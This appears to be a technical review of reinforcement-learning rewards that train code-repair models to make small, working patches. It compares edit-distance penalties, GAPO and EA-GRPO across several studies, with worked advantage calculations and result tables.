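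Suppose eight rollouts earn 0.30, 0.40, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.49 and 1.00. The mean is about 0.496, so GRPO encourages only the exact match and discourages the other seven. The narrowest interval containing four rewards runs from 0.43 to 0.46, so Q is 0.445. GAPO therefore also encourages the rollouts at 0.45, 0.46 and 0.49, though far less than the exact match. When a few very low scores pull the mean below Q, GAPO discourages some rollouts that GRPO would encourage.

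Encouraging near misses is debatable because a near miss may be broken code, but GAPO beat GRPO on exact-match accuracy for all nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested, by 0.53 to 4.35 points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which rose from 40.05% to 44.40%. GAPO also improved DAPO, a GRPO variant that skips tasks whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, by 0.61 to 2.32 points on the eight models that could be trained with DAPO.

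Most of the benefit depends on using Q in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. When Zhang and colleagues used Q in the numerator but kept the ordinary standard deviation in the denominator, the 7-billion-parameter model's gain over GRPO fell from 4.35 points to 0.18, and the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with GRPO.

An edit penalty also produces graded rewards, so one very large rewrite could shift a group's mean in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested GAPO only with their likeness reward, so their results don't show whether it would help with an edit penalty.

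## Subtracting an edit penalty from the test reward

The most direct way to include patch size in a reward is to subtract it. A passing repair earns a fixed bonus minus a penalty for unnecessary changes, and a failing repair earns a low fixed value. Zhu and colleagues trained models with such a reward and then tested them on types of bug absent from the training data.

### The reward

Let C be the corrupted program, G the reference repair, M the model's repair and d the normalized token edit distance. The reward is

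reward = −0.2, if M fails a test or does not parse

reward = 0.1 − (d(M, C) − d(G, C)), if M passes every test

The part in brackets is the excess edit distance. It has a weight of 1, so an excess of 0.05 lowers the reward for a passing repair by 0.05.

Suppose a function has 80 tokens and one of them is wrong. The reference patch replaces that token, so d(G, C) is 1/80, or 0.0125. The table shows the scores for six attempts at the repair. The last column gives each attempt's advantage if the six formed one GRPO group. Here the advantage is the reward minus the group mean.

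| Attempt | Tokens edited | Excess edit distance | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.19 |
| Same fix, and a new name for a variable that occurs four times | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.14 |
| Same fix, and a 10-token guard | 11 | 0.11 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| Same fix, and 20 tokens of input validation | 21 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Working rewrite that replaces 41 of the 80 tokens | 41 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
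| Any patch that fails the tests | any number | not used | −0.20 | −0.11 |

Returning the code unchanged also earns −0.2, because the starting code always fails its tests.

In this group, training lowers the probability of the working rewrite almost three times as strongly as that of the failing patch. This follows from the reward's constants. A passing repair earns 0.1 − excess and a failing one earns −0.2, so the passing repair earns less whenever its excess is above 0.3. Zhu and colleagues point this out when they introduce the reward.

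How much extra code fits under the limit depends on the length of the function and the kind of edit. In the 80-token function, a passing patch that replaces 25 tokens has an excess of exactly 0.3 and ties with a failure. A patch can insert more tokens than it can replace, because d divides by the length of the longer version. It could fix the bug, insert up to 34 more tokens and still beat a failure. In the shortest function in the group's benchmark, which has 32 tokens, ten needless replacements put a working patch below a broken one. In the longest, which has 364 tokens, it takes 110.

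Large working patches like these are common. The group collected 8,195 passing repairs from five leading models and found that 2,036, about a quarter, had an excess edit distance above 0.3. Under this reward, each of those would have earned less than a patch that didn't work.

The reference patch affects training only in groups where some rollouts pass and others fail. Since d(G, C) is the same for every rollout on a task, it adds the same amount to every passing reward. If the whole group passes, that amount cancels when the trainer subtracts the mean, and only the size of each patch matters. In a mixed group, it raises the passing rewards relative to the failures, so tasks that need larger fixes get more room. If the 80-token function had ten wrong tokens instead of one, a working patch could reach a distance of 0.425 from the starting code, instead of 0.3125, before its reward fell below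 that of a failed rollout.

### Training on planted bugs

The main experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues took programs from DeepCoder, a public collection of programming problems with tests, and inserted one to ten bugs in each. As with their benchmark, they kept only programs that then failed their tests. They used 4,141 of these to train the model and 400 to evaluate it.

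The training bugs came from 14 families, such as off-by-one errors in loop ranges, swapped arithmetic operators and inverted conditions. To check whether the model had learned a general habit or only how to undo these bugs, the group wrote 20 more families and used them only for testing. Some swap one built-in function for another, such as `min` for `max` or `any` for `all`. Others swap `break` and `continue`, reverse the arguments of `zip`, change the separator in a string join or drop a filter from a list comprehension.

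The trainer sampled 16 repairs for each training program, and a run of 100 steps took about three hours on eight A100 GPUs. A repair that fixes nine of ten planted bugs still receives a reward of −0.2.

The comparison includes three other ways to train the same model on the same programs:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the reference repairs as its example answers.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning (rSFT) first samples eight repairs per program from the model itself and discards those that fail. It then trains the model to reproduce the three that are closest to the reference.
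- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of one relative to the other. Here the preferred answer is the passing repair closest to the reference and the rejected answer is the passing repair furthest from it.

All three methods learn from a fixed set of examples, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) keeps sampling new repairs from the model as it changes.

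### Results on familiar and held-out bugs

The table averages excess edit distance over passing repairs. The last column shows the change in score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark where models write solutions to programming problems from scratch. The untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Pass rate, training bug types | Excess, training bug types | Pass rate, held-out bug types | Excess, held-out bug types | LiveCodeBench change (points) |
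|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| rSFT | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| RL with edit penalty | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

SFT comes close to solving the task when the test bugs are the same types as the training bugs. On held-out types it fixes fewer than half of the programs, so its tiny edit distance is measured on only 183 repairs. It also cuts the model's LiveCodeBench score by almost half. The model seems to have learned to reverse specific types of bugs at the expense of other skills.

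The other three methods had nearly the same held-out pass rate, with DPO ahead of RL by half a percentage point, or two programs out of 400. They differed in how much code they changed. The RL model's average excess was about half that of the DPO and rSFT models, and it was nearly the same on familiar and held-out bugs (0.046 and 0.050). The DPO model made very small edits on the training bug types, but its excess more than quadrupled on the held-out ones.

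RL may have had an advantage because it sampled 16 repairs per program, while rSFT and DPO chose from eight. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the RL run with smaller groups. With eight rollouts, the held-out pass rate was 76.3% and the excess was 0.030. With four, they were 75.5% and 0.046. The pass rate falls slightly as the groups shrink, but the excess goes down and then up again. This looks like ordinary variation between runs, so a difference of 0.02 in excess is probably too small to mean much. The gap between RL and DPO in the table is about twice that.

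The group also repeated the comparison with exactly one bug per program in training and testing. This version includes the untrained model, which passed 74.5% of the tasks with an average excess of 0.089. RL barely changed the pass rate (75.3%) but cut the excess to 0.024. rSFT had a similar pass rate (75.8%) but reduced the excess only to 0.061. DPO cut the excess further than RL, to 0.013, but its pass rate dropped to 64.0%. RL does not always produce the smallest patches, but in both versions it shrank them while keeping the pass rate close to the best of the four methods.

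When the group trained larger Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, excess edit distance again fell steadily during training, and the pass rate stayed the same or improved.

Two other projects train models to make small repairs without an edit penalty in a reinforcement learning reward. *Less is More* (2025) introduced AdaPatcher, which uses one model to mark the buggy lines and another to repair them. The second model is trained by preference learning to change less. Yang and colleagues built PAFT, a form of supervised fine-tuning that gives extra weight to tokens the fixed program shares with the buggy one. On Defects4J, PAFT repaired 10.1% of bugs at the first attempt, compared with 5.9% for AdaPatcher, and its median edit distance was 42 characters, compared with 61.

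Zhu and colleagues could not run AdaPatcher in full because its bug locator needs records of the program's execution, which their data lacks. They trained only its preference-learning stage, which uses a variant of DPO called DPO-positive. On the held-out bugs, the resulting model passed 71.8% of tasks with an excess of 0.064, so the RL model did better on both measures.

### Which part of the reward did the work

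The group trained the same model with four versions of the reward to separate the effects of its terms. The figures are for held-out bug types, and the last column shows added cognitive complexity.

| Reward | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Edit distance only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Edit distance and added complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
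| Full reward (correctness and edit distance) | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

The model trained on correctness alone produced working repairs with almost four times the excess of those from the model trained on the full reward. It also solved 19 fewer of the 400 tasks, so the edit penalty did not reduce correctness on these bugs.

Adding a complexity term made the results worse, and the model trained with it even added more complexity than the one trained on correctness alone. Most one-token fixes don't change the complexity measure, and Zhu and colleagues suspect it is too coarse for such small repairs.

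In the edit-distance-only row, the model passed a surprising 77.5% of the tasks. The group attributes this to the dataset, where the correct repair is to undo a planted bug, which is also about the smallest change that could work. A model that can already fix most of these bugs therefore loses very little by keeping its edits small. Real bugs often need larger changes. If the right fix takes 40 new lines, rewarding only small edits would push the model away from it.

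The result is still a little odd, because unchanged code gets the best possible score on size alone, with an excess of −d(G, C). In the 80-token function with one wrong token, leaving the bug in place would earn 0.0125 more than fixing it. That is a weak incentive next to the 0.5 that separates the reference patch from the rewrite in the table of scores, but with ten wrong tokens it grows to 0.125. A model that always left the code unchanged would have failed every task, yet this one had a good pass rate. Either the incentive was too weak to matter over the length of the run, or failing repairs still earned −0.2 in this version. The paper does not specify how the edit-only reward treated failures. If failing repairs did earn −0.2, the "edit only" reward would still include a smaller bonus for passing, and the good pass rate would be much less surprising.

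### Small adapters and real Java bugs

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. The rank is the width of those matrices, so a low rank limits how much training can change the model. Zhu and colleagues trained adapters of several ranks with the same reward.

| Rank | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | LiveCodeBench change (points) |
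|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 0.166 | −2.2 |
| 8 | 77.5% | 0.112 | −2.2 |
| 16 | 80.5% | 0.087 | −0.5 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 0.065 | −1.1 |
| 64 | 79.7% | 0.051 | +0.1 |
| All weights trained | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The pass rate stops improving at rank 16, while the excess keeps falling until rank 64, where it matches training all the weights. The group concludes that minimal editing is mostly a preference the model can learn rather than a new coding skill. The table fits that reading, since the rank 64 adapter gets the whole benefit while changing far fewer numbers than full training does. The comparison does not measure how much of the preference a prompt instruction could supply without training.

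All of these tests use planted bugs in Python. To test the trained models on bugs that people had written, the group ran them on the Java bugs in Defects4J whose fix stays within one method. The models had seen no Java during this training. The 4-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, and its excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The 14-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 40.3 tokens to 34.5, and its excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074.

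The models fixed very few of these bugs either way. The pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 14.9% to 14.5% for the larger one. Since the edit figures cover only passing repairs, they come from a small set of bugs, probably the easier ones. The tendency to make smaller edits carried over to a new language and to real mistakes, but these models are too weak to show whether it would hold on harder bugs, where a fix may need to be long.

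### Setting the value of a failure

The −0.2 for a failing repair matters because, in an earlier LoRA run by the same project, a bug in the reward gave failing repairs 0 and passing repairs less than 0, so the model learned never to produce working code. A blog post described the bug in April 2026, some months before the paper.

Suppose 12 of 16 GRPO rollouts pass with an average reward of −0.1 and the other four fail with a reward of 0. The group mean is −0.075, so each failure has an advantage of +0.075 and the average passing repair has one of −0.025. Training therefore makes the failing repairs more likely. As failures become more common, the mean rises toward 0 and the advantages of the remaining successes fall. A single passing repair with the same −0.1 reward among 15 failures would have an advantage of about −0.094. Once all 16 rollouts fail, every reward and advantage is 0 and the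 updates stop. If the model later writes a working repair, the next update makes that repair less likely.

The training algorithm subtracts the group mean, which removes any constant that all the rewards share, so a bonus of 0.1 and a failure value of −0.2 give the same advantages as a bonus of 0.3 and a failure value of 0. Only the gap between the two values matters, relative to the size of the edit penalty. Zhu and colleagues use a gap of 0.3. If they had kept the bonus of 0.1 but left failures at 0, the gap would have been 0.1. In their sample of 8,195 passing repairs from leading models, 4,119 had an excess above 0.1, so about half would have scored below a failure.

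Before training, one can compare the lowest reward a working patch can get with the reward for a broken one. Excess edit distance is always below 1, because d never exceeds 1 and the reference patch always changes something. So with a penalty weight of 1, a gap of 1 between the passing and failing test rewards guarantees that every passing patch earns more than every failing one, and a failure value of −0.9 would be enough.

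The failure value matters only in groups that contain both passing and failing rollouts. If every rollout passes, it never appears, and if every rollout fails, it cancels out. The share of mixed groups depends on the model and the tasks. In one training run by Zhan and colleagues, which used six rollouts per task and a different reward, 35% of groups were mixed, while every rollout passed in 51% and every rollout failed in 14%.

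Zhan and colleagues worked out a similar guarantee for a reward that treats its two terms separately. They standardize the test results within each group, do the same for a second term, and then add the two with weights 1 − λ and λ. After standardizing, the test scores of a passing and a failing rollout always differ by at least 2, with the smallest difference when half the group passes. For any other term, two values in a group of G rollouts can differ by at most √(2G). A passing rollout is therefore certain to come out ahead when

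λ < 2 / (2 + √(2G))

For groups of six the limit is 0.37, and for groups of 16 it is 0.26. Larger groups need a smaller weight because a single outlier can lie further from the rest. The second term in Zhan and colleagues' own reward combines how many of the bugs a patch fixed with the share of its edited lines that the fixes needed, which also lets them rank rollouts when all of them fail. The proof does not depend on this choice of term, so the limit also applies to a standardized size penalty. The limit describes a worst case, and they note that the arrangement of scores that reaches it is rare for their own reward.

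A cap on the penalty also limits how far a working patch can fall. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BoostAPR*, used one for repairs to whole codebases. They sampled four patches for each bug, ran the tests, and gave each patch a target score:

target = w₁ × (1 if the patch applies, else 0) + w₂ × (share of tests passed) − γ × min(η × patch size, maximum)

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict this target from the patch alone, without the bug report, and used its predictions as the reward for training a 32-billion-parameter model with PPO. The size penalty therefore affects the policy indirectly, through what the reward model learned about long patches.

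Because of the cap, a patch of any length loses at most γ times the maximum, and the target gives no reason to shrink a patch that is well past the cap. The cap does not guarantee that a working patch outscores a broken one, though, because this target gives partial credit for tests. If w₂ were 1 and the largest possible penalty were 0.1, a long patch that passes all 100 tests would lose 0.10 to the penalty. A tiny, penalty-free patch that fails one test would lose only 0.01, so it would score 0.09 higher.

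The trained model solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 17.8% before any training. Most of the improvement came from training on the learned reward as a whole. None of the ablations removes the size term, so they don't show whether it made patches smaller or affected how many problems the model solved.

Making the gap wide enough to protect every working patch can also reinforce large rewrites. Take a hard task where two of eight rollouts pass, both by rewriting half the function, with an excess of 0.5. Under the reward that Zhu and colleagues used, the two successes get −0.4 and the six failures get −0.2. The advantages are −0.15 for the successes and +0.05 for the failures, so training moves the model away from the only solutions it has found. With a failure value of −0.9, the advantages are +0.375 for the successes and −0.125 for the failures, so training reinforces both the solutions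 and the tendency to rewrite.

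## Applying the penalty only when the model already succeeds

A penalty of fixed strength applies even to hard tasks for which the only working patches the model has found are rewrites. Ke and colleagues give every working patch the full reward, whatever its size, until about four in five rollouts for a task pass, and only then give larger working patches slightly less than smaller ones. In their method, PRepair, the model first plants bugs in correct programs and then learns to repair them with this conditional reward, using a training method they call Edit-Aware Group Relative Policy Optimization (EA-GRPO).

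### Planting the bugs

Realistic programs that are mostly correct but contain a small fault are scarce, so Ke and colleagues have the model produce them. They start with 2,869 Python tasks from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and 3,033 Verilog tasks from an earlier training set. Each task has a correct solution and a way to check it. They prompt the model to plant bugs that are hard to notice but cause crashes or wrong results, and to leave the formatting alone. The model writes 32 broken versions of each solution.

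Some of these versions are bound to be similar, so the trainer keeps only four per task, choosing the set whose most similar pair has the lowest similarity. The similarity of two versions is 1 minus the edit cost between them. Suppose the model broke a correct five-line `retry` in four ways: with `range(limit + 1)`, with `range(limit - 1)`, with `if not call():` and with a last line that returns `True`. The two `range` bugs are on the same line, so those versions differ on one line in five and have a similarity of 0.8. Any other pair differs on two lines and has a similarity of 0.6. If the trainer had to keep three of the four, it would drop one of the `range` bugs.

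The trainer then discards any version that still passes all its tests. About nine in ten remain, which gives the 10,242 Python and 11,200 Verilog programs mentioned earlier. Because the selection favors versions far from all the others, it probably picks more multi-line bugs than a random choice would.

### Calculating the reward

The repair prompt contains the task description and the broken code, and it doesn't ask for small edits. The model samples eight repairs of each broken program, and the trainer scores them as follows:

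1. It runs the tests and computes the share of the group that passes. If this is below a threshold α, each passing repair earns 1, each failing repair earns 0, and the remaining steps don't apply.
2. Otherwise, it computes the edit cost of each passing repair (line edits per line of broken code).
3. It standardizes these costs by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The result, z, is positive for repairs larger than the average passing one and negative for smaller ones.
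4. It puts z through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A repair of average size gets 0.5.
5. It multiplies that value by a coefficient β and subtracts the product from 1. Failing repairs still earn 0.

For a passing repair in a group that reaches the threshold, the reward is therefore

reward = 1 − β / (1 + e^(−z))

The main experiments use α = 0.8 and β = 0.05. Suppose seven of eight repairs pass, six of them with an edit cost of 0.1 and one, a rewrite, with 0.8. The group's accuracy of 0.875 is above α, so the penalty applies. The seven edit costs have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.245, so z is −0.41 for the small repairs and +2.45 for the rewrite. The sigmoid of these values is 0.40 and 0.92. The reward is therefore 1 − 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.980 for each small repair, 1 − 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.954 for the rewrite, and 0 for the failing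 repair.

If β is below 1, a working patch always earns more than a broken one. The sigmoid never reaches 1, so the penalty stays below β and a working patch earns more than 1 − β. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, score a working patch below a broken one when the working patch's excess edit distance is above 0.3.

A correct answer can earn more than a failure and still have a negative advantage. *DRPO* (2025), a study of length penalties for reasoning models, gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. After a length penalty, the correct answers earn 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest falls from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages a correct answer. This can't happen with EA-GRPO at β = 0.05 if the group contains a failure, because every passing repair earns more than 0.95 and the mean of eight rewards that include a zero is at most 0.875. At β = 0.25, the rewrite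 in the example would earn 0.770, just under the group mean of 0.771.

The formula compares each repair with the broken program and with the other repairs, so it doesn't need a reference patch. PRepair has reference patches because every broken program started as a correct solution, but the same reward would work on any task with tests.

### Why the penalty matters most when every rollout passes

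Ke and colleagues keep GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which has a large effect on a penalty this small. The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight. Each group has one working rewrite with an edit cost of 0.8, and all its other working patches have an edit cost of 0.1.

| Rollouts that pass | Penalty applies | Small working patch | Working rewrite | Failing patch |
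|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | yes | +0.38 | −2.65 | none |
| 7 of 8 | yes | +0.39 | +0.31 | −2.64 |
| 4 of 8 | no | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

In the group with seven passes, training makes the rewrite more likely, almost as strongly as it does the small patches. In the group with eight, it discourages the rewrite as strongly as a broken patch in the row below. The rewrite's reward is only about 0.026 below those of the other passing patches in both groups, but the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. With one failure in the group, the standard deviation is 0.32, which triples the gap. With no failures, it is about 0.009, which multiplies the gap by more than a hundred.

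Without the division, the rewrite in the all-passing group would have an advantage of −0.023, while the failing patch in the group with seven passes would have −0.85. The penalty would then be a weak signal in training instead of one of the strongest.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels β in groups where every rollout passes. The reward differences and their standard deviation are both proportional to β, so the advantages are the same for β = 0.01 and β = 0.5. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) contains a similar proof for length penalties on pairs of wrong answers. With eight rollouts and α = 0.8, β matters only when exactly seven pass, because it cancels when all eight pass, and six of eight (75%) is below the threshold.

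The size of the rewrite also makes no difference in these examples. If seven working patches change one line and the eighth changes two, the eighth still gets −2.65, because standardizing the edit costs already puts a lone outlier the same distance from the mean, whatever its size. A reasonable fix that is one line longer than the others is therefore discouraged as strongly as a full rewrite.

The reward resembles an earlier one for shortening a model's reasoning. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) multiplied correctness by 1 minus a penalty, which was a coefficient times the sigmoid of the standardized answer length. The method has no accuracy threshold. It compares each answer's reward with the mean of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the coefficient keeps its effect in every group of answers. On a 7-billion-parameter model,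 it shortened reasoning by 16% on a hard mathematics competition, with slightly higher accuracy, and by about half on easy word problems.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tested the same form as a baseline and found it much harsher. A coefficient of 0.01 cut the average answer on one mathematics benchmark from 5,788 tokens to 1,349. A coefficient twenty times as large cut it only a little further, to 1,265, as expected if the division cancels most of the coefficient. Accuracy fell from 87.2% with ordinary GRPO to 76.0% with the smaller coefficient and 60.5% with the larger. Their own method drops groups where every answer earns the maximum reward, because normalization inevitably penalizes some good answers there. EA-GRPO puts most of its pressure on those groups. Code repair may tolerate this better, since penalizing patch size, unlike penalizing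 the length of the reasoning, leaves the model free to reason at length.

Thresholds on group accuracy also first appeared in work on reasoning length. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) applies its length penalty only to the groups with the highest share of correct answers in each batch. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) penalizes length when a group's share of correct answers reaches a cutoff, and rewards longer reasoning below it. It introduced the cutoff because a relative length penalty on its own could still shorten reasoning and lower accuracy.

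A relative penalty can also change patch size with little effect on the average reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when a rollout's reward depends on the others in its group, GRPO trains each rollout to beat the others. If a relative term always adds up to the same total, as with win rates inside a group, no policy can raise the group's average reward through it, yet GRPO still pushes toward the winners. The EA-GRPO penalty is nearly of this kind. A group of eight one-line fixes and a group of eight long rewrites of equal length both earn 0.975 per rollout. Patches shrink during training only because the rollouts in a group differ in size and each update favors the smaller ones. The reward curve therefore can't show whether patches are growing or shrinking, so a trainer has to track edit cost separately.

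### Results on Python and Verilog

Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, once with EA-GRPO and once with a reward for correctness alone, using the same data and number of steps. The Python test, HumanEvalFix, has 164 functions with hand-planted bugs. Ke and colleagues built the Verilog test by planting 352 bugs in programs from the collection that supplied their training tasks, so the Python test is more independent. The last three columns give fix_1@1, the minimal-edit rate from the earlier table.

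| Language and model size (parameters) | Passes tests, correctness only | Passes tests, EA-GRPO | Minimal and passing, untrained | Minimal and passing, correctness only | Minimal and passing, EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 3 billion | 80.5% | 79.1% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
| Python, 7 billion | 89.8% | 91.2% | 60.7% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Verilog, 3 billion | 47.9% | 52.6% | 34.1% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
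| Verilog, 7 billion | 68.4% | 68.7% | 36.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

The larger Verilog model improved most over correctness-only training. With EA-GRPO, its fix_1@1 was 68.11% and its pass rate 68.66%, so about 99% of its working repairs were no larger than the reference. The result was similar when edits were counted in tokens instead of lines, with 67.66% for EA-GRPO and 16.34% for correctness-only training. On the rounding function described earlier, the correctness-only model replaced everything, while the EA-GRPO model only swapped the two function calls.

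EA-GRPO worked least well on the smaller Verilog model, where it raised fix_1@1 by only three points over the untrained model. The gain came from passing more often, while the share of working repairs that were minimal fell from about 74% to 71%. The accuracy threshold may be part of the reason. If rollouts pass independently, at least seven of eight pass in only 3.5% of groups at a 50% pass rate, compared with 81% at a 90% pass rate. The smaller Verilog model passed only about half of its tests even after training, so the penalty probably applied to few of its groups. The smaller Python model started at a similar pass rate but rose to about 80%, which would have brought more of its groups over the threshold.

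The table gives limited support to Ke and colleagues' conclusion that asking for fewer edits also produces more correct repairs. Compared with correctness-only training, EA-GRPO changed the pass rate by −1.5, +1.4, +4.7 and +0.3 points. Only the 4.7-point gain looks large next to ordinary variation between training runs. Zhan and colleagues ran their own method three times at each of two model sizes and found standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.9 points.

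The pass rate for one attempt also doesn't capture a loss that matters when a tool samples several repairs and keeps one that works. Before training, the smaller Python model had an 86.48% chance of solving a task within ten attempts. This rose to 88.43% after correctness-only training but fell to 81.09% after EA-GRPO, a drop of 5.4 points from the untrained model, or about nine of the 164 tasks. Nine extra attempts raised the untrained model's chance of success by 33 points and the EA-GRPO model's by only two. The EA-GRPO model was more reliable on the tasks it could solve, but its samples were so alike that repeating an attempt rarely helped. The other three models showed no comparable loss, with ten-attempt scores after EA-GRPO between half a point below and six points above their untrained scores.

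### Other languages and decoding speed

Ke and colleagues also trained models on one language and tested them on the other. Training the larger model on Python with the correctness-only reward lowered its Verilog pass rate from 57.12% to 48.81% and its fix_1@1 from 36.38% to 10.88%. Large rewrites therefore carried over to Verilog and did more damage there. For EA-GRPO, training curves show the pass rate in the new language staying steady while fix_1@1 rises. This agrees with the Java tests by Zhu and colleagues, where smaller edits carried over from Python at nearly the same pass rate.

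Smaller edits also make a model faster when the serving system uses the broken program as a draft of the answer. Suppose the system proposes K draft tokens at a time and the model accepts each with probability R, stopping at the first mismatch. The expected number of tokens per step is

1 + R + R² + … + R^K = (1 − R^(K+1)) / (1 − R)

Ke and colleagues approximate R as 1 minus the edit cost. With ten draft tokens, an edit cost of 0.6 gives about 1.7 tokens per step and an edit cost of 0.1 gives about 6.9. Real edits come in clusters and the system has other overheads, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. On Verilog, EA-GRPO raised the share of accepted draft tokens from 49.8% to 60.1% and increased speed by 16%, from 24.3 to 28.2 tokens per second. On Python, speed rose by 6%, from 29.7 to 31.5 tokens per second.

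### Testing the threshold and the coefficient

The threshold α is meant to protect correctness on hard tasks, and β sets how much reward a large patch loses. Ke and colleagues varied both for the larger Python model. In the last row, no group can reach the threshold, so the reward depends on correctness alone.

| α | β | Pass rate | Minimal and passing (fix_1@1) | Within twice the reference's edits (fix_2@1) |
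|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.73% | 81.74% | 88.93% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.06% | 80.27% | 84.09% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19% | 81.62% | 89.54% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78% | 77.93% | 86.62% |
| 1.1 | none | 89.82% | 47.44% | 60.88% |

The first row doesn't support the claim by Ke and colleagues that a low threshold penalizes every group and leads the model to neglect correctness. With α = 0, the penalty applies to every group with a passing repair, and the result is almost the same as with α = 0.8. The pass rate differs by less than half a percentage point, which is less than one task out of 164, and fix_1@1 is slightly higher without the threshold. The results with α = 0.5 are worse, but the coefficient there is also four times as large, so the effect of the threshold can't be isolated.

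The threshold probably matters so little at β = 0.05 because GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation. In the group where four of eight rollouts pass, removing the threshold would change the rewrite's advantage only from +1.00 to +0.96, because the gap between passing and failing is so much larger than the penalty. GRPO already makes the penalty weak in mixed groups and strong in all-passing ones, which is most of what the threshold is for. The threshold should matter more with a larger β, or if the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, but the ablation does not test either case.

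Raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 at α = 0.8 lowered the pass rate by 2.4 points. It didn't make patches smaller either, since fix_1@1 fell by 3.7 points and the share of working repairs that were minimal fell from 90% to 88%. This fits the arithmetic above, where the larger coefficient changes nothing in all-passing groups and, in groups with one failure, removes the encouragement for correct but bulky patches. The model trained with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 had a lower pass rate than the untrained model (86.28%), and giving it five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved only from 85.06% to 85.36%.

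Ke and colleagues say that the best values of α and β depend on how hard the dataset is, and they leave automatic tuning to future work. Small changes in α may also have no effect. With eight rollouts, for example, any value above 0.75 and up to 0.875 requires seven passes.

### A rerun on newer models

Zhan and colleagues reran EA-GRPO as a baseline on Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, keeping α = 0.8 and β = 0.05. They trained on single-line Python bugs with six rollouts per task instead of eight, and the prompt already included an instruction to make minimal edits.

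| Model size (parameters) | Pass rate, correctness only | Pass rate, EA-GRPO | Lines edited, correctness only | Lines edited, EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 55.1% | 53.3% | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| 9 billion | 63.9% | 59.3% | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| 27 billion | 76.3% | 77.3% | 7.9 | 2.7 |

Patch size fell at every model scale, and edit precision rose by 25 to 34 points. However, the pass rate was 1.8 points lower than with correctness-only training for the smallest model and 4.6 points lower for the middle one. Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop to the weak correlation between patch size and passing. They took both settings from the ablation on the older 7-billion-parameter model, so retuning them might have narrowed the gap.

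They also replayed the rollouts from one of their own training runs through different rewards and counted the groups that gave no signal because every advantage was zero. These made up 65% of groups with the test reward alone and 48% with EA-GRPO, which gives passing patches of different sizes different rewards. In most of the all-passing groups that still gave no signal, the six rollouts had produced the same fix, so there was nothing left to learn from comparing them. Groups where all six rollouts failed gave no signal under either reward, because EA-GRPO gives every failure 0, however close it came to passing.

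In a separate test, the models received 1,512 correct programs along with the usual claim that they contained bugs. EA-GRPO models returned the code unchanged much more often than models trained on correctness alone (44.4% against 26.9% for the 27-billion-parameter model). But at every model size, they also broke slightly more of the programs. The largest EA-GRPO model made 16.6% of the programs fail their tests, compared with 12.6% after correctness-only training.

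## Multiplying edit size by test success

A reward can also multiply a score for small edits by a score for working code. If failing patches always get 0 for the second score, they earn nothing, however small they are. Zhong and colleagues multiplied two such scores in CROCODIL, their method for training models to edit Rust functions. But their score for working code gives partial credit, so returning a function unchanged can earn more than a correct edit.

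### Models editing each other's code

Development teams often use several AI assistants, so one model ends up editing code that another wrote. Zhong and colleagues tested whether models change more of that code than of their own. They took pull requests from open-source Rust projects, split them into single functions, and had five models write their own version of each function as it stood before the pull request. If a draft failed the tests, one copy of the model compared it with the developer's code and described the fix in prose, and another copy made the repair without seeing the developer's code. Every model then applied the pull request's change to every version, including its own.

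The four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's in 14 of 16 pairings, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. On the 0-to-1 scale of edit size described earlier, GPT-OSS 20B averaged 0.30 on its own code and 0.39 on code by Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku, the only closed model, showed little difference.

Each pairing compares different sets of functions, because each model wrote working versions of only some of them. After filtering, 603 functions remained for Qwen3.5 35B and 79 for Olmo3 7B. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in the functions rather than from who wrote them.

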